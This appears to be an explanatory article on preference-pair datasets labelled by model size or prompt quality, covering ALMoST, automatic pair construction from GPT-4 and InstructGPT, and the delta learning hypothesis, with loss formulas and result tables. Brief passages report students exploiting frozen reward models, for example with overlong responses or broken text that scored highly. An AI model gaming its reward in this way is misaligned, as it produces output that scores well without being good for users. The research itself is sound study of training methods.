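# Model size and sampling setup as implicit preference labels

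## Preference pairs and labels inferred from how a response was made

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one labeled *chosen* (better) and the other *rejected* (worse). Developers train language models on large collections of these pairs, usually late in training, to turn a model that can already continue text into a useful assistant. Usually people or a second language model decide which response is better. A cheaper method is to infer the labels from how the responses were produced, without reading either one. For example, the larger model's answer may be labeled as chosen, or the answer that came from the better prompt. Labels inferred this way are called implicit labels.

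The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a simple example of a preference pair. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The chosen poem opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the instruction throughout. The rejected poem opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and ignores it. "Chosen" means only that a response is better than the other one in the pair. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from a pair in which both responses are wrong, as long as the better one is labeled "chosen".

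### What the pairs train

Developers can use preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. They then use the scores to steer a chat model, either through reinforcement learning or by keeping only the best of several responses. A judge also evaluates responses, but it is a language model that developers prompt to score or compare them in text. Many judges are ordinary chat models, though some developers train special ones.

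The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which every response has a hidden strength and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference. Training minimises this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score, turns the difference into a probability that the chosen response wins, and applies a penalty that grows as that probability falls. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half and the penalty is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by two points, the penalty drops to 0.13, and if it trails by two points, the penalty is 2.13. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the penalty unchanged, so the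 loss teaches an ordering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that the loss does not directly show whether any response is good in absolute terms.

A chat model can also learn from pairs with no reward model in between. It normally goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, which trains a model to imitate given responses by making their words more probable. SFT has no use for a rejected response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses both halves of the pair. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and minimises

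loss = −log σ( β log[ π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x) ] − β log[ π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the frozen copy. In words: work out how much more probable the chosen response has become since the start, do the same for the rejected response, and penalise the model unless the chosen one has gained on the other. The constant β sets how tightly training ties the model to its starting point. The form is that of the reward-model loss, with a change in probability standing in for the score.

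Rafailov and colleagues also showed that each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and that the update is larger the more wrongly the model currently orders the two. Once a model has learned to order some kind of pair correctly, a pair of that kind with its labels swapped therefore causes a larger update than a correctly labeled one, because the model's correct ordering is treated as a serious error.

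### Generators

Implicit labels attach to the generator, which is a model together with its prompt and sampling settings. The prompt may contain demonstrations, also called shots, which are worked examples for the model to imitate, such as a complete exchange between a user and a helpful assistant. The main sampling setting is temperature. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likely ones. At zero, the model always picks the most probable option, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely options more often. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range for producing several candidate responses, and zero as a common choice for judges, whose ratings should be consistent. The same model with two different prompts, or at two different temperatures, counts as two generators.

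### Three kinds of label

A judged label comes from a person or a model that compared the two responses. In mathematics, a program can sometimes check the final answers against a known solution instead. Judged labels are standard but fallible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and gave the same preference only 68.0% of the time. Model judges are more consistent but have their own biases. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which length, formatting and resemblance to the judge's own writing influenced the verdict. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias.

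A developer can also create a preference pair by taking a decent answer, deleting a step or inserting a false figure, and marking the spoiled version as rejected. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) suggest such "targeted corruptions" as an easy source of pairs. Each label is almost certain to be correct because the developer introduced the defect deliberately. However, a model trained on these pairs learns only about defects that somebody thought to insert.

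An implicit label can be assigned without reading the responses or knowing of a defect in one of them. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes ALMoST, a system that ranks responses by the size of the model and by the number and quality of the demonstrations it was given. Geng and colleagues kept only the size rule, which labels the larger model's response as the chosen one. Full training pipelines have since used this rule, including that of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers paired answers from a Qwen 3 model of 32 billion parameters with answers from one of 0.6 billion.

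The line between damage and implicit labelling is not always sharp. Lambert's recipe for the goldfish poems is to prompt a model twice, once with the instruction about the letter g and once without it, and then store both poems under the full prompt. Nobody edits either poem, so the label follows from how each one was made. But leaving out the instruction almost guarantees a specific fault in the resulting poem, whereas a small model's answers are generally worse but any one of them may be fine.

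### The rule and what it assumes

Given two generators A and B and a set of prompts, the dataset builder decides once that A ranks above B. For every prompt x, the builder draws a response from each generator and marks the response from A as chosen and the response from B as rejected. The label depends only on the source, so it would stay the same if either response were replaced by gibberish. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs built this way, every label comes from the single decision to rank A above B.

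For that judgment to do the work of 100,000, three things have to be true.

The labels depend on the higher-ranked generator being better on average, on the prompts used and by the standard that matters. Geng and colleagues tested small models from the Qwen 2.5 family on eleven benchmarks. The version with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 45.8 and the version with 0.5 billion averaged 34.3, but on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the smaller model scored 25.3 and the larger one 14.1. Someone who built pairs from DROP-like questions with these two models, and wanted whatever DROP measures, could well have most of the labels the wrong way round. The choice of standard matters as much as the choice of prompts, since a ranking based on mathematics scores is weak evidence about which model gives safer advice.

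Labeling the stronger generator's answer as preferred assumes that its average advantage carries over to enough individual pairs. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, distinguish the difference in capability between two generators from the difference in quality within one pair. The labeling rule fixes the first, but the second varies by chance. Suppose the quality of each generator's answers to a given prompt follows a bell curve, with the same spread for both. If the stronger generator's average is half a standard deviation higher, its answer is better about 64% of the time. With a lead of one standard deviation, this rises to 76%, which still leaves about a quarter of the labels wrong. With a lead of two, it reaches 92%.

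People who use the rule acknowledge that it can mislabel pairs. Kim and colleagues write that their assumptions are "often wrong" for single responses, because sampling is random, and they filter their pairs before training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, call model size a noisy proxy at the level of individual pairs. The usual measure of this noise is label agreement, the share of pairs on which the implicit label matches a judge, a person or a known correct answer. Geng and colleagues found 80.5% agreement with OpenAI's GPT-4o for their best dataset. How much agreement is enough depends on how the errors affect training.

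**The label should not be predictable from features unrelated to quality.** A feature such as length or bold text is spurious when it predicts the label without making a response better. Curci and colleagues define the condition precisely. For every spurious feature, guessing that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and tossing a coin when both or neither have it, should be right exactly half the time. Suppose the larger model's answer is always the chosen one, and that the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller model in 30%, independently of each other. Only the larger model uses them in 49% of pairs, and both or neither use them in 42%, so the guess is right in 49% + 21% = 70% of cases. A feature can appear in both sets of answers without doing harm, as long as it appears at the same rate in each.

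A model in training can exploit spurious features that predict the winner. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses a simplified model to show that, in DPO, relying on such features lowers the loss, just as relying on real quality does. Curci and colleagues argue that this can spoil training even if the labels are right and the larger model really is better.

Two studies of human-labelled data suggest how well the source of a response alone can predict preferences. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a study of models that score generated video, a predictor given only the identities of the two systems that made the clips matched 74.1% to 78.2% of people's preferences. *Style over Substance* (2026) audits preferences between written descriptions of emotion. A simple classifier identified which system had written a text 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance, and a probe that used only the systems'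 identities scored 65.5, close to the 66.5 and 66.8 of two trained judges.

In both studies people had compared the outputs, so the source only partly predicted the label. Under an implicit rule with two fixed generators, the source determines the label every time. Strictly speaking, this assumption is therefore false for any pair of models with recognisable styles, and what matters in practice is how easily training picks up style instead of quality. Judged data from a larger pool of models is partly protected from this problem, since the same model's answers are chosen on some prompts and rejected on others.

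### Why developers accept the risk

The most obvious reason to infer labels this way is cost. Lambert puts the cost of serious human preference data at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. An AI judge is far cheaper. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o annotation for Tülu 3, an open model trained on preference data from 271,000 prompts, cost about $10,000. The size rule eliminates the annotation cost. It also lets both responses come from small models. With a 3-billion-parameter model producing the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation. An annotation cost of $10,000 is negligible for a large company but significant for a university group that wants to try twenty versions of a dataset.

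The other reason is to avoid depending on a stronger model. Kim and colleagues wanted to build an assistant without relying on proprietary systems such as ChatGPT, whose outputs many open models of the time had copied. Judging answers directly also has a limit that more money does not remove, because on hard enough tasks neither people nor existing models can reliably tell which answer is better. With the implicit rule, a developer only needs grounds for believing that one generator is stronger than another, and a parameter count or a published benchmark table often provides them.

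## ALMoST: ranking responses by model size and prompt

In 2023 Kim and colleagues at the South Korean company NAVER and the university KAIST trained a chat model called ALMoST (Aligned Language Model with Synthetic Training dataset). Its reward model learned from implicit labels based on three rules of thumb: a response is better if it comes from a larger model, a prompt with more demonstrations, or a prompt with better demonstrations. They based the first two rules on an experiment Anthropic published in 2021.

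### The evidence from 2021

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared five language models with 200 million to 52 billion parameters. These models had only learned to continue text. To make them act as assistants, the researchers began the prompt with 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They called this the HHH prompt, for helpful, honest and harmless. Hired workers then typed in their own requests, saw replies from two different models, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The workers made about 6,000 of these choices.

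Each model had roughly four times as many parameters as the next one down. The larger model won 66% of the comparisons between 200 and 800 million parameters, 60% between 800 million and 3 billion, 66% between 3 and 13 billion, and 55% between 13 and 52 billion. The result was clearer when the models differed more in size, and the 13-billion model beat the 200-million one 87% of the time. Askell and colleagues doubt that the two largest models were equally capable. They attribute the narrow margin to the workers, who had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. They may be right, but labeling the 52-billion model's replies as chosen would still have contradicted these workers on 45% of the pairs.

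The evidence about prompts is much more limited. The researchers compared the full prompt with a single-conversation version only for the two largest models. The full prompt won 56% of the time at 13 billion parameters and 53% at 52 billion. Kim and colleagues cite no comparison of good demonstrations with bad ones, so their third rule began as an assumption.

ALMoST used Meta's LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, so each was only about twice the size of the one below. In the 2021 results, ratings rose about evenly with each doubling up to 13 billion parameters, and six doublings gave a win rate of 87%. At that rate, one doubling would give a win rate of roughly 58%. LLaMA is a different family of models, so this rough estimate may not carry over, but it suggests that size alone would have mislabeled around four in ten pairs of responses from models of neighbouring sizes.

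Two other findings from 2021 don't fit the rules well. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones. On programming tests, the prompt helped the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models but made the smaller ones worse, apparently because it confused them.

### Five generators and one ranking

Kim and colleagues wrote ten queries by hand and had the 30-billion LLaMA model produce more like them. They threw out near-duplicates and queries that mentioned pictures or videos, and ended up with about 10,000. Five generators then answered every query at temperature 1.0:

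| Generator | Model | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| A | LLaMA 30B | 3 "Faithful" |
| B | LLaMA 30B | 5 HHH |
| C | LLaMA 13B | 3 HHH |
| D | LLaMA 7B | 3 HHH |
| E | LLaMA 7B | 1 HHH |

The HHH demonstrations come from the 2021 prompt. For the Faithful ones, the team rewrote some of those conversations so that the assistant answers more fully. In one original conversation, a user asks whether it is important to add salt when making spaghetti, and the assistant asks whether the user means adding it to the water. In the Faithful version, the assistant says yes and gives four numbered points, then gives a complete recipe when asked. In practice, the "better demonstrations" had longer, more direct and more structured answers.

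The ranking A > B > C > D > E applied to every query. Five responses make ten pairs, with A ranked above the other four, B above three, C above two, and D above E.

The ALMoST paper shows four responses to a query about the most widely spoken language in South America. Generator A answered Spanish, gave 410 million speakers, added 17.7 million Brazilians, and gave a total of 537 million, which is not the sum of those figures and exceeds the continent's population. B replied that it didn't know offhand and would do a quick web search, though it couldn't search the web. C wrote one sentence naming Spanish, and D wrote only "Spanish."

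The fixed ranking turns these four responses into six pairs. A's response, which contains invented statistics, is chosen in three of them. B's non-answer is chosen in two, over C and D, which both answered the question. Only the remaining pair, C over D, looks harmless, and the difference between those two responses is a matter of taste.

### Where the three rules conflict

Each rule compares generators that differ in just one of three respects, which are model size, number of demonstrations and demonstration quality. Together, the rules can rank one generator above another if it is at least as good in all three respects and better in at least one. If each generator is better in a different respect, the rules can't rank them, so the ordering is what mathematicians call a partial order.

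The order of nine of the ten ALMoST pairs follows from the three rules. B has a larger model and more demonstrations than C, C differs from D only in model size, and D differs from E only in the number of demonstrations. The exception is A and B, which both use the 30-billion-parameter model, but A has better demonstrations and B has more of them. ALMoST ranks A first, which amounts to a fourth rule that the quality of demonstrations outweighs their number.

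ALMoST has only one conflict because it uses so few generators. Combining three model sizes with one, three or five HHH demonstrations would make nine generators and 36 pairs. In nine of those pairs, the larger model would have fewer demonstrations, such as a 13-billion-parameter model with one demonstration and a 7-billion-parameter model with five. Ranking all the pairs would require knowing how many extra demonstrations make up for a smaller model. The only way to find out is to measure how good the responses are, which requires the judging that the method was supposed to avoid.

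The choice of generators also affects what a reward model can learn from the pairs. A's responses are always chosen and E's are always rejected, while C's are chosen twice and rejected twice. Including the middle generators therefore gives some protection against the reward model learning to recognise which generator wrote a response. This protection doesn't extend to A's numbered lists, which are always in the chosen response. The pairs also include no comparison between better and worse demonstrations with everything else held equal.

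### The test against Alpaca

Kim and colleagues checked their ranking by comparing each generator with Alpaca-7B, a model Stanford researchers had trained on answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT. GPT-4 scored both models' answers to 80 questions. It scored each pair twice, once in each order, because it tended to favour whichever answer came first, giving 160 verdicts per generator. The test included three generators that supplied no training pairs.

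| Generator | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1 HHH (E) | 12 | 15 | 133 |
| 7B, 3 HHH (D) | 12 | 14 | 134 |
| 7B, 5 HHH | 15 | 17 | 128 |
| 13B, 3 HHH (C) | 17 | 17 | 126 |
| 30B, 5 HHH (B) | 39 | 21 | 100 |
| 7B, 3 Faithful | 52 | 14 | 94 |
| 13B, 3 Faithful | 59 | 19 | 82 |
| 30B, 3 Faithful (A) | 77 | 13 | 70 |

The results support the rule that larger models write better responses. With three Faithful demonstrations, wins rose from 52 to 59 to 77 as the model grew. With three HHH demonstrations, they rose from 12 to 17 between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The jump from 17 to 39 at 30 billion is harder to attribute to size, because that generator also had two more demonstrations.

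There is almost no evidence for the rule that more demonstrations produce better responses. Going from one demonstration to three added no wins and one loss, and going to five added three wins. Kim and colleagues write that more demonstrations slightly improve the win rate. The label that ranks D above E depends on this rule alone, so by this test it is close to chance.

Rewriting the demonstrations had by far the largest effect. It raised the 7-billion model's wins from 12 to 52 and the 13-billion model's from 17 to 59. The small model with Faithful demonstrations did better than the 30-billion model with five HHH demonstrations, so ranking by size alone would have ordered those two incorrectly. Ranking A above B also looks right, at 77 wins to 39.

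The comparison is indirect because each generator was compared with Alpaca, not with the other generators. The judge was also a language model, and the Faithful demonstrations produce the long, organised answers that such judges tend to rate highly, so part of the jump from 12 to 52 may be due to format. Win totals are also averages, so they don't measure label agreement.

### Two filters, one of them trained on human votes

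Kim and colleagues found that noise in the raw pairs made reward-model training unstable, so they filtered them twice.

The first filter uses simple checks to remove responses that contain or begin with phrases such as "I don't know" or "well", including B's reply about South America. It also keeps a pair only if the chosen response is longer than the rejected one or longer than M − S/2, where M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the response lengths for that query. When a query asked what the assistant could say about the moon, generator C asked what the user would like to know, while D gave several facts. The ranking preferred C's response, but the length test removed the pair.

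Suppose the five responses to a query have these lengths in characters: A 500, B 900, C 100, D 300 and E 200. The mean is 400 and the standard deviation about 283, so the threshold is about 259. The pair A over B stays because A, although shorter than B, is above the threshold. C over D and C over E are removed because C is shorter than both D and E and below the threshold. The other seven pairs stay because the chosen response is longer.

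The second condition was meant to stop the reward model from simply learning that longer responses are better. It reduces the problem but cannot remove it. The length test discards only pairs in which the chosen response is no longer than the rejected one, so the chosen response is longer in a larger share of the remaining pairs. In the example, that share rises from seven of ten pairs to seven of eight.

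For the second filter, the team trained a separate reward model on about 20,000 pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. They kept an ALMoST pair only when this model gave a higher score to the response labeled as better. Askell and colleagues had used the same kind of data in 2021, scoring each answer by the logarithm of its upvotes and adding a point if the asker accepted it.

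After both filters, 13,687 pairs remained. If the team formed all ten pairs for each of 10,000 queries, about one in seven survived. The surviving labels are no longer purely implicit, since each one also passed a check by a model trained on human votes. Kim and colleagues count 18 human annotations in their method (ten seed queries and eight demonstrations), but this count excludes those votes.

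### How good the reward model was

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model on the surviving pairs and tested it on part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. The test measures how often the model gives the higher score to the response that a person preferred.

| Training data or rule | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | – | 50.0% |
| Always choose the longer response | – | 59.4% |
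| StackExchange votes only | 25,057 | 63.7% |
| ALMoST pairs, both filters | 13,687 | 65.2% |
| ALMoST pairs, no StackExchange filter | not given | 63.3% |
| ALMoST pairs, no keyword and length filter | not given | 55.5% |
| Human labels, single-turn only | 11,738 | 65.2% |
| Human labels, all | 43,835 | 71.8% |

ALMoST's best result is the tie at 65.2%, where its pairs did as well as a similar number of human-labeled ones, even though only the human-labeled pairs came from the same dataset as the test. Kim and colleagues also say that their reward model reaches 90% of the performance of one trained on all the human data, which is the ratio of 65.2 to 71.8. Because random guessing scores 50%, it is more informative to compare the gains over chance, which are 15.2 and 21.8 points. By that measure, their model reaches about 70% of the performance of the one trained on all the human data.

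It is less clear how much the generator ranking contributed to the 65.2%. Training on StackExchange votes alone gave 63.7%, slightly more than the ALMoST pairs gave without those votes. The ranking may well have helped, but combining the two sources beat either one alone by less than two points, and the table has no error margins.

The 55.5% is the most worrying figure, because it is lower than the score for always choosing the longer response. The figure is also ambiguous. The table lists the two filters as if they were removed one after the other, in which case 55.5% is the result for unfiltered labels. According to the text, leaving out the keyword and length filter lowers the score by about ten points, which matches the drop from 65.2 and could mean that the StackExchange filter was still in place. The first reading seems more likely, since it would be odd for a model to score only 55.5%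 when trained on pairs filtered by one that scores 63.7%. Either way, the ranking was not much use without the keyword and length filter.

Kim and colleagues' filtered reward model beats the longer-response rule, which they take as a sign that the filter prevents a length bias. The result does show that the model learned something besides length, but a model could score 65.2% and still give length too much weight. A proper check would compare responses of similar length.

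### The finished chat model

The team next had generator A write four responses at each turn of a simulated conversation and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This gave them about 20,000 demonstrations, which they used for SFT on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

Human raters preferred the resulting model to Alpaca-7B on 55% of questions and to Dolly-v2, a model trained on human-written answers, on almost 59%. It beat Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, on 25% of questions and tied on another 25%. However, it did worse than the original LLaMA on other tasks. Accuracy at predicting the missing word in a passage fell from 72.1% to 65.4%, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing gives 25%, fell from 31.3% to 28.9%.

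In a side experiment, changing the demonstrations in the prompt helped more than adding the reward model trained on implicit labels. Kim and colleagues trained versions of the model by SFT alone and had GPT-4 compare them with Alpaca. With HHH demonstrations and no reward model, the win rate was 15%. Switching to Faithful demonstrations, which involved rewriting three conversations, raised it to 40%, and letting the reward model pick among four responses raised it to 54.3%.

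### Later reward models and judges

*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of alignment goals, lists ALMoST under feedback synthesised by models, next to methods in which a language model scores responses. ALMoST differs from those methods because its ranking step does not use a model to evaluate the responses. The approach did not become a standard source of labels for reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes their training data as responses ranked by people, by known correct answers or by language-model judges.

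Several later projects use strong and weak generators but get their labels elsewhere. *J4R* (2025) trains a judge for reasoning problems on responses from a 7-billion-parameter model and two models with at least 70 billion parameters. The range of sizes was meant to add variety, and each response was labelled by whether its final answer was correct. *VA-Judger* (2026) trains a judge of generated video with sound on human preferences, and uses the gap between generators to choose easy examples. The judge starts with pairs from different models, where the difference in quality is large, and then moves on to harder ones. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives a reason for caution about labels based on how a response was made. It cites studies in which reward models trained on deliberately spoiled responses learned the patterns of the editing and generalised poorly.

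*QUBRIC* (2026) relies indirectly on the assumption that the stronger model's response is better. It gives a language model a query with two responses, one from a strong teacher model and one from the model in training, and tells it that the teacher's is better. The language model then writes a rubric, a list of specific points for grading later answers. It is instructed to turn whatever the better response does well, and the worse one lacks, into critical requirements. If the teacher made a mistake that the other model avoided, the mistake could become a requirement.

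The reward model most similar to ALMoST's comes from Microsoft Research. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained smaller "student" models to learn from GPT-5-Chat's text without access to its internal probabilities. They trained a reward model, with the usual reward-model loss, to score GPT-5-Chat's response above the student's on every prompt, and trained the student to raise its own score. They kept updating the reward model on the student's new responses as the student changed. GPT-4o's score for a Qwen2.5 student with 14 billion parameters rose from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 for plain imitation of GPT-5-Chat and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat itself.

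They also tried freezing the reward model before training the student, as ALMoST did. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with responses of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), far longer than the teacher's. Continually updating the reward model kept training stable for thousands of steps but did not entirely prevent the problem. On the main test set, the 14-billion-parameter student's answers grew from 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329.

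ALMoST reported no such collapse, but its setup left little opportunity for one. Its settings imply about 156 rounds of reinforcement learning, and it capped responses at 128 tokens. A frozen reward model trained on source labels may be safe for choosing among four responses but unsafe for a long run of optimisation.

Results also depend on the weaker generator. Chi and colleagues got worse results when they skipped an initial round of imitation, and suggest that the reward model could then tell student from teacher too easily. A follow-up, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), shows that the learned reward depends explicitly on which student responses are used as the rejected examples. Its method keeps old student responses in the reward model's training data to make the reward more stable.

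Other work doesn't rank generators but still uses the source of a text to label it. In 2021, Askell and colleagues began training a preference model by having it distinguish human-written text from model-written text, and found that this helped. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) cites a text reward model trained without annotators to prefer the real continuations of web pages over continuations taken from other pages.

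*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in separating a response's source from its quality. Its reward model, POLAR, scores a candidate response against a reference response. In the first stage of training, it learns to give a higher score when both come from the same model than when they come from different ones, without any information about which model is stronger. It is then trained on human rankings of three responses so that its scores reflect what people prefer.

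Dou and colleagues tested the first stage by training a chat model by reinforcement learning, using reward models trained with and without that stage. The chat model's average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 60.8 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained only on the human rankings, and to 63.2 with one that had first learned to recognise sources. Recognising the source of a response is useful in POLAR because people decide afterwards what counts as better, whereas in ALMoST it is a shortcut that can mislead the reward model.

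## Pairs from two models, with the larger model's answer preferred

ALMoST used five generators, two filters and a reward model. Most later work that applies the size rule uses only two models, which answer the same prompts, and trains the chat model directly on the resulting pairs with DPO or a close variant.

### Judged pools and fixed pairs

Many preference datasets mix responses from several models without using the size rule. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset from 2023, contains responses from models ranging in strength from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. GPT-4 scores the responses to each prompt, and pairs usually use the highest-scoring response as chosen and one of the others as rejected. Tülu 3 uses the same method with newer models. Its pool has 22 models, including Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o, according to *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), a talk about bringing academic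 work into large training projects. GPT-4o also scores the responses.

In a pool labeled by a judge, knowing which model wrote a response helps predict the label, because strong models win more often. But the judge still decides each pair and can choose the weaker model's answer when it is better, whereas the size rule always prefers the larger model's answer.

Datasets labelled by a judge are easy to confuse with datasets labelled by model size, because both contain large models' answers on one side and small models' answers on the other. Good results from UltraFeedback or Tülu 3 are evidence that a judge's labels work, but they provide little evidence about whether the size rule works, even if the judge's choices follow model size closely.

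### GPT-4 over ChatGPT over InstructGPT

Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023), at Microsoft Research and the University of California, San Diego, described an early version of the two-model method in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*. To avoid paying for a judge, they ranked three OpenAI models once and applied that ranking to every prompt. They estimated that having GPT-4 annotate pairs for the five million training examples for Microsoft's Orca model would cost $150,000.

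The ranking was based on measured strength, not parameter counts, and came from the leaderboard of Alpaca Eval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 beat InstructGPT in 95.3% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 83.5%, and ChatGPT beat InstructGPT in 89.4%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons and ranked its own answers first, but no other step used a judge. If the same win rates held on the training prompts, GPT-4 as judge would disagree with the labels on about one pair in 20 for GPT-4 over InstructGPT, and one in six for GPT-4 over ChatGPT.

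Xu and colleagues collected all three models' answers to the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca dataset. They first trained the student, LLaMA 7B, to imitate ChatGPT's answers. They then continued training it in several ways and had GPT-4 compare each resulting model with the one trained only to imitate ChatGPT. An epoch is one pass through the data. The second test set, WizardLM, has 218 prompts.

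| Further training | Wins on Alpaca Eval | Wins on WizardLM |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4's answers, 1 epoch | 65.1% | 71.3% |
| DPO, GPT-4 over InstructGPT, 1 epoch | 70.4% | 66.2% |
| SFT on GPT-4's answers, 3 epochs | 72.8% | 64.4% |
| The same 3 epochs of SFT, then 1 epoch of DPO | 77.3% | 80.6% |

After one epoch, which method is better depends on the test set. The last two rows are more informative. After three epochs of imitation, the student had learned most of what it could by copying GPT-4, but training on the pairs still added 4.5 points on one test and 16.2 on the other. The pairs contain the same GPT-4 answers, so the only new material was InstructGPT's answers, used as examples of what to move away from.

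The table lacks a useful comparison, a fourth epoch of imitation. The larger experiment includes further imitation as a control. It started from Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model already trained on GPT-4's outputs, which had a 50.8% win rate against ChatGPT on Alpaca Eval. Further SFT on GPT-4's answers left the rate at 50.4%, while DPO with GPT-4's answers preferred to InstructGPT's raised it to 55.0%. On WizardLM, the SFT and DPO versions each had a 51.0% win rate against ChatGPT.

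Xu and colleagues also compared the three possible pairings, this time starting from LLaMA without the first round of imitation. GPT-4 over InstructGPT gave the best result on Alpaca Eval (59.6% wins), followed by GPT-4 over ChatGPT (56.0%) and ChatGPT over InstructGPT (48.6%). They suggest that the widest gap works best because it produces the fewest wrong labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 over ChatGPT is the narrowest gap of the three by the leaderboard's win rates, and it still beat ChatGPT over InstructGPT by more than seven points. The quality of the chosen answers seems to have mattered as well. None of the three did better than imitating GPT-4 from the same starting point, which gave 61.2%.

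The team also ordered the pairs from easy to hard. Training began with GPT-4 over InstructGPT, where the difference should be obvious, and the chance of drawing a harder pair, ChatGPT over InstructGPT, rose linearly from zero to one over the epoch. This raised the win rate on Alpaca Eval from 70.4% to 72.5%, while the opposite order lowered it to 68.8%. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these differences could easily be luck. On WizardLM, the hard-to-easy order won more often against the ChatGPT imitator (74.1% versus 71.3%), but the easy-to-hard order won more often against a model trained on GPT-4's answers (57.4% versus 47.4%).

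The training method mattered much more than the order. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), an alternative to DPO that uses the same fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers in every pair, won only 22.9% to 41.3% of comparisons on Alpaca Eval. It did worst when trained on pairs with GPT-4's answer chosen over InstructGPT's, the same pairs that gave DPO its best results.

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to train the student with reinforcement learning, but the student then won no comparisons. Asked for a vegan version of a fried rice recipe, it produced a string of broken words about red pepper and "Rotisserie vegetables". The reward model scored this at 34.6 and a sensible recipe at 22.2. Xu and colleagues think the reward model had probably learned to rely on differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT. Their reinforcement learning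 setup may also have contributed to the failure. When they used two reward models from the OpenAssistant project instead, the text became coherent again, but the student still won only 36.1% of comparisons on Alpaca Eval.

### Learning from answers no better than your own

In all the successful runs, the chosen answers came from a model far stronger than the student, so training on the pairs was partly another way of copying GPT-4. Geng and colleagues asked whether the chosen answers had to be good. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak response over a weaker one, even when imitating the better response would make the model worse.

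They began with a pilot on UltraFeedback, aiming to improve Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models were rated 1103 and 1176 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. They removed all responses from models rated above 1100, which were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM 70B. The highest-rated of the 14 remaining models was Vicuna 33B, at 1091. They called the resulting dataset UltraFeedback-Weak and trained both Llamas on it in two ways. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

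| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Training the models to imitate the chosen responses made them considerably worse, especially the larger model, whose score on AlpacaEval 2 (a later version of Alpaca Eval) fell from 24.9 to 8.9. Training them to prefer those same responses over worse ones helped a little.

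The pilot doesn't test the size rule, because GPT-4's scores still determined the labels. It also doesn't rule out that some chosen responses were better than the student's own. Vicuna is rated 12 points below the smaller Llama, so it should win about 48% of votes between the two, and the chosen response was the best of several.

A second experiment removed both problems. Geng and colleagues took 50,000 prompts and used Llama 3.1 8B's answers, generated at temperature zero, as the chosen responses and Llama 3.2 3B's answers as the rejected ones. They then trained the 8B model on these pairs, so every chosen response was one it could already write.

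| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, labels reversed | 63.2 |

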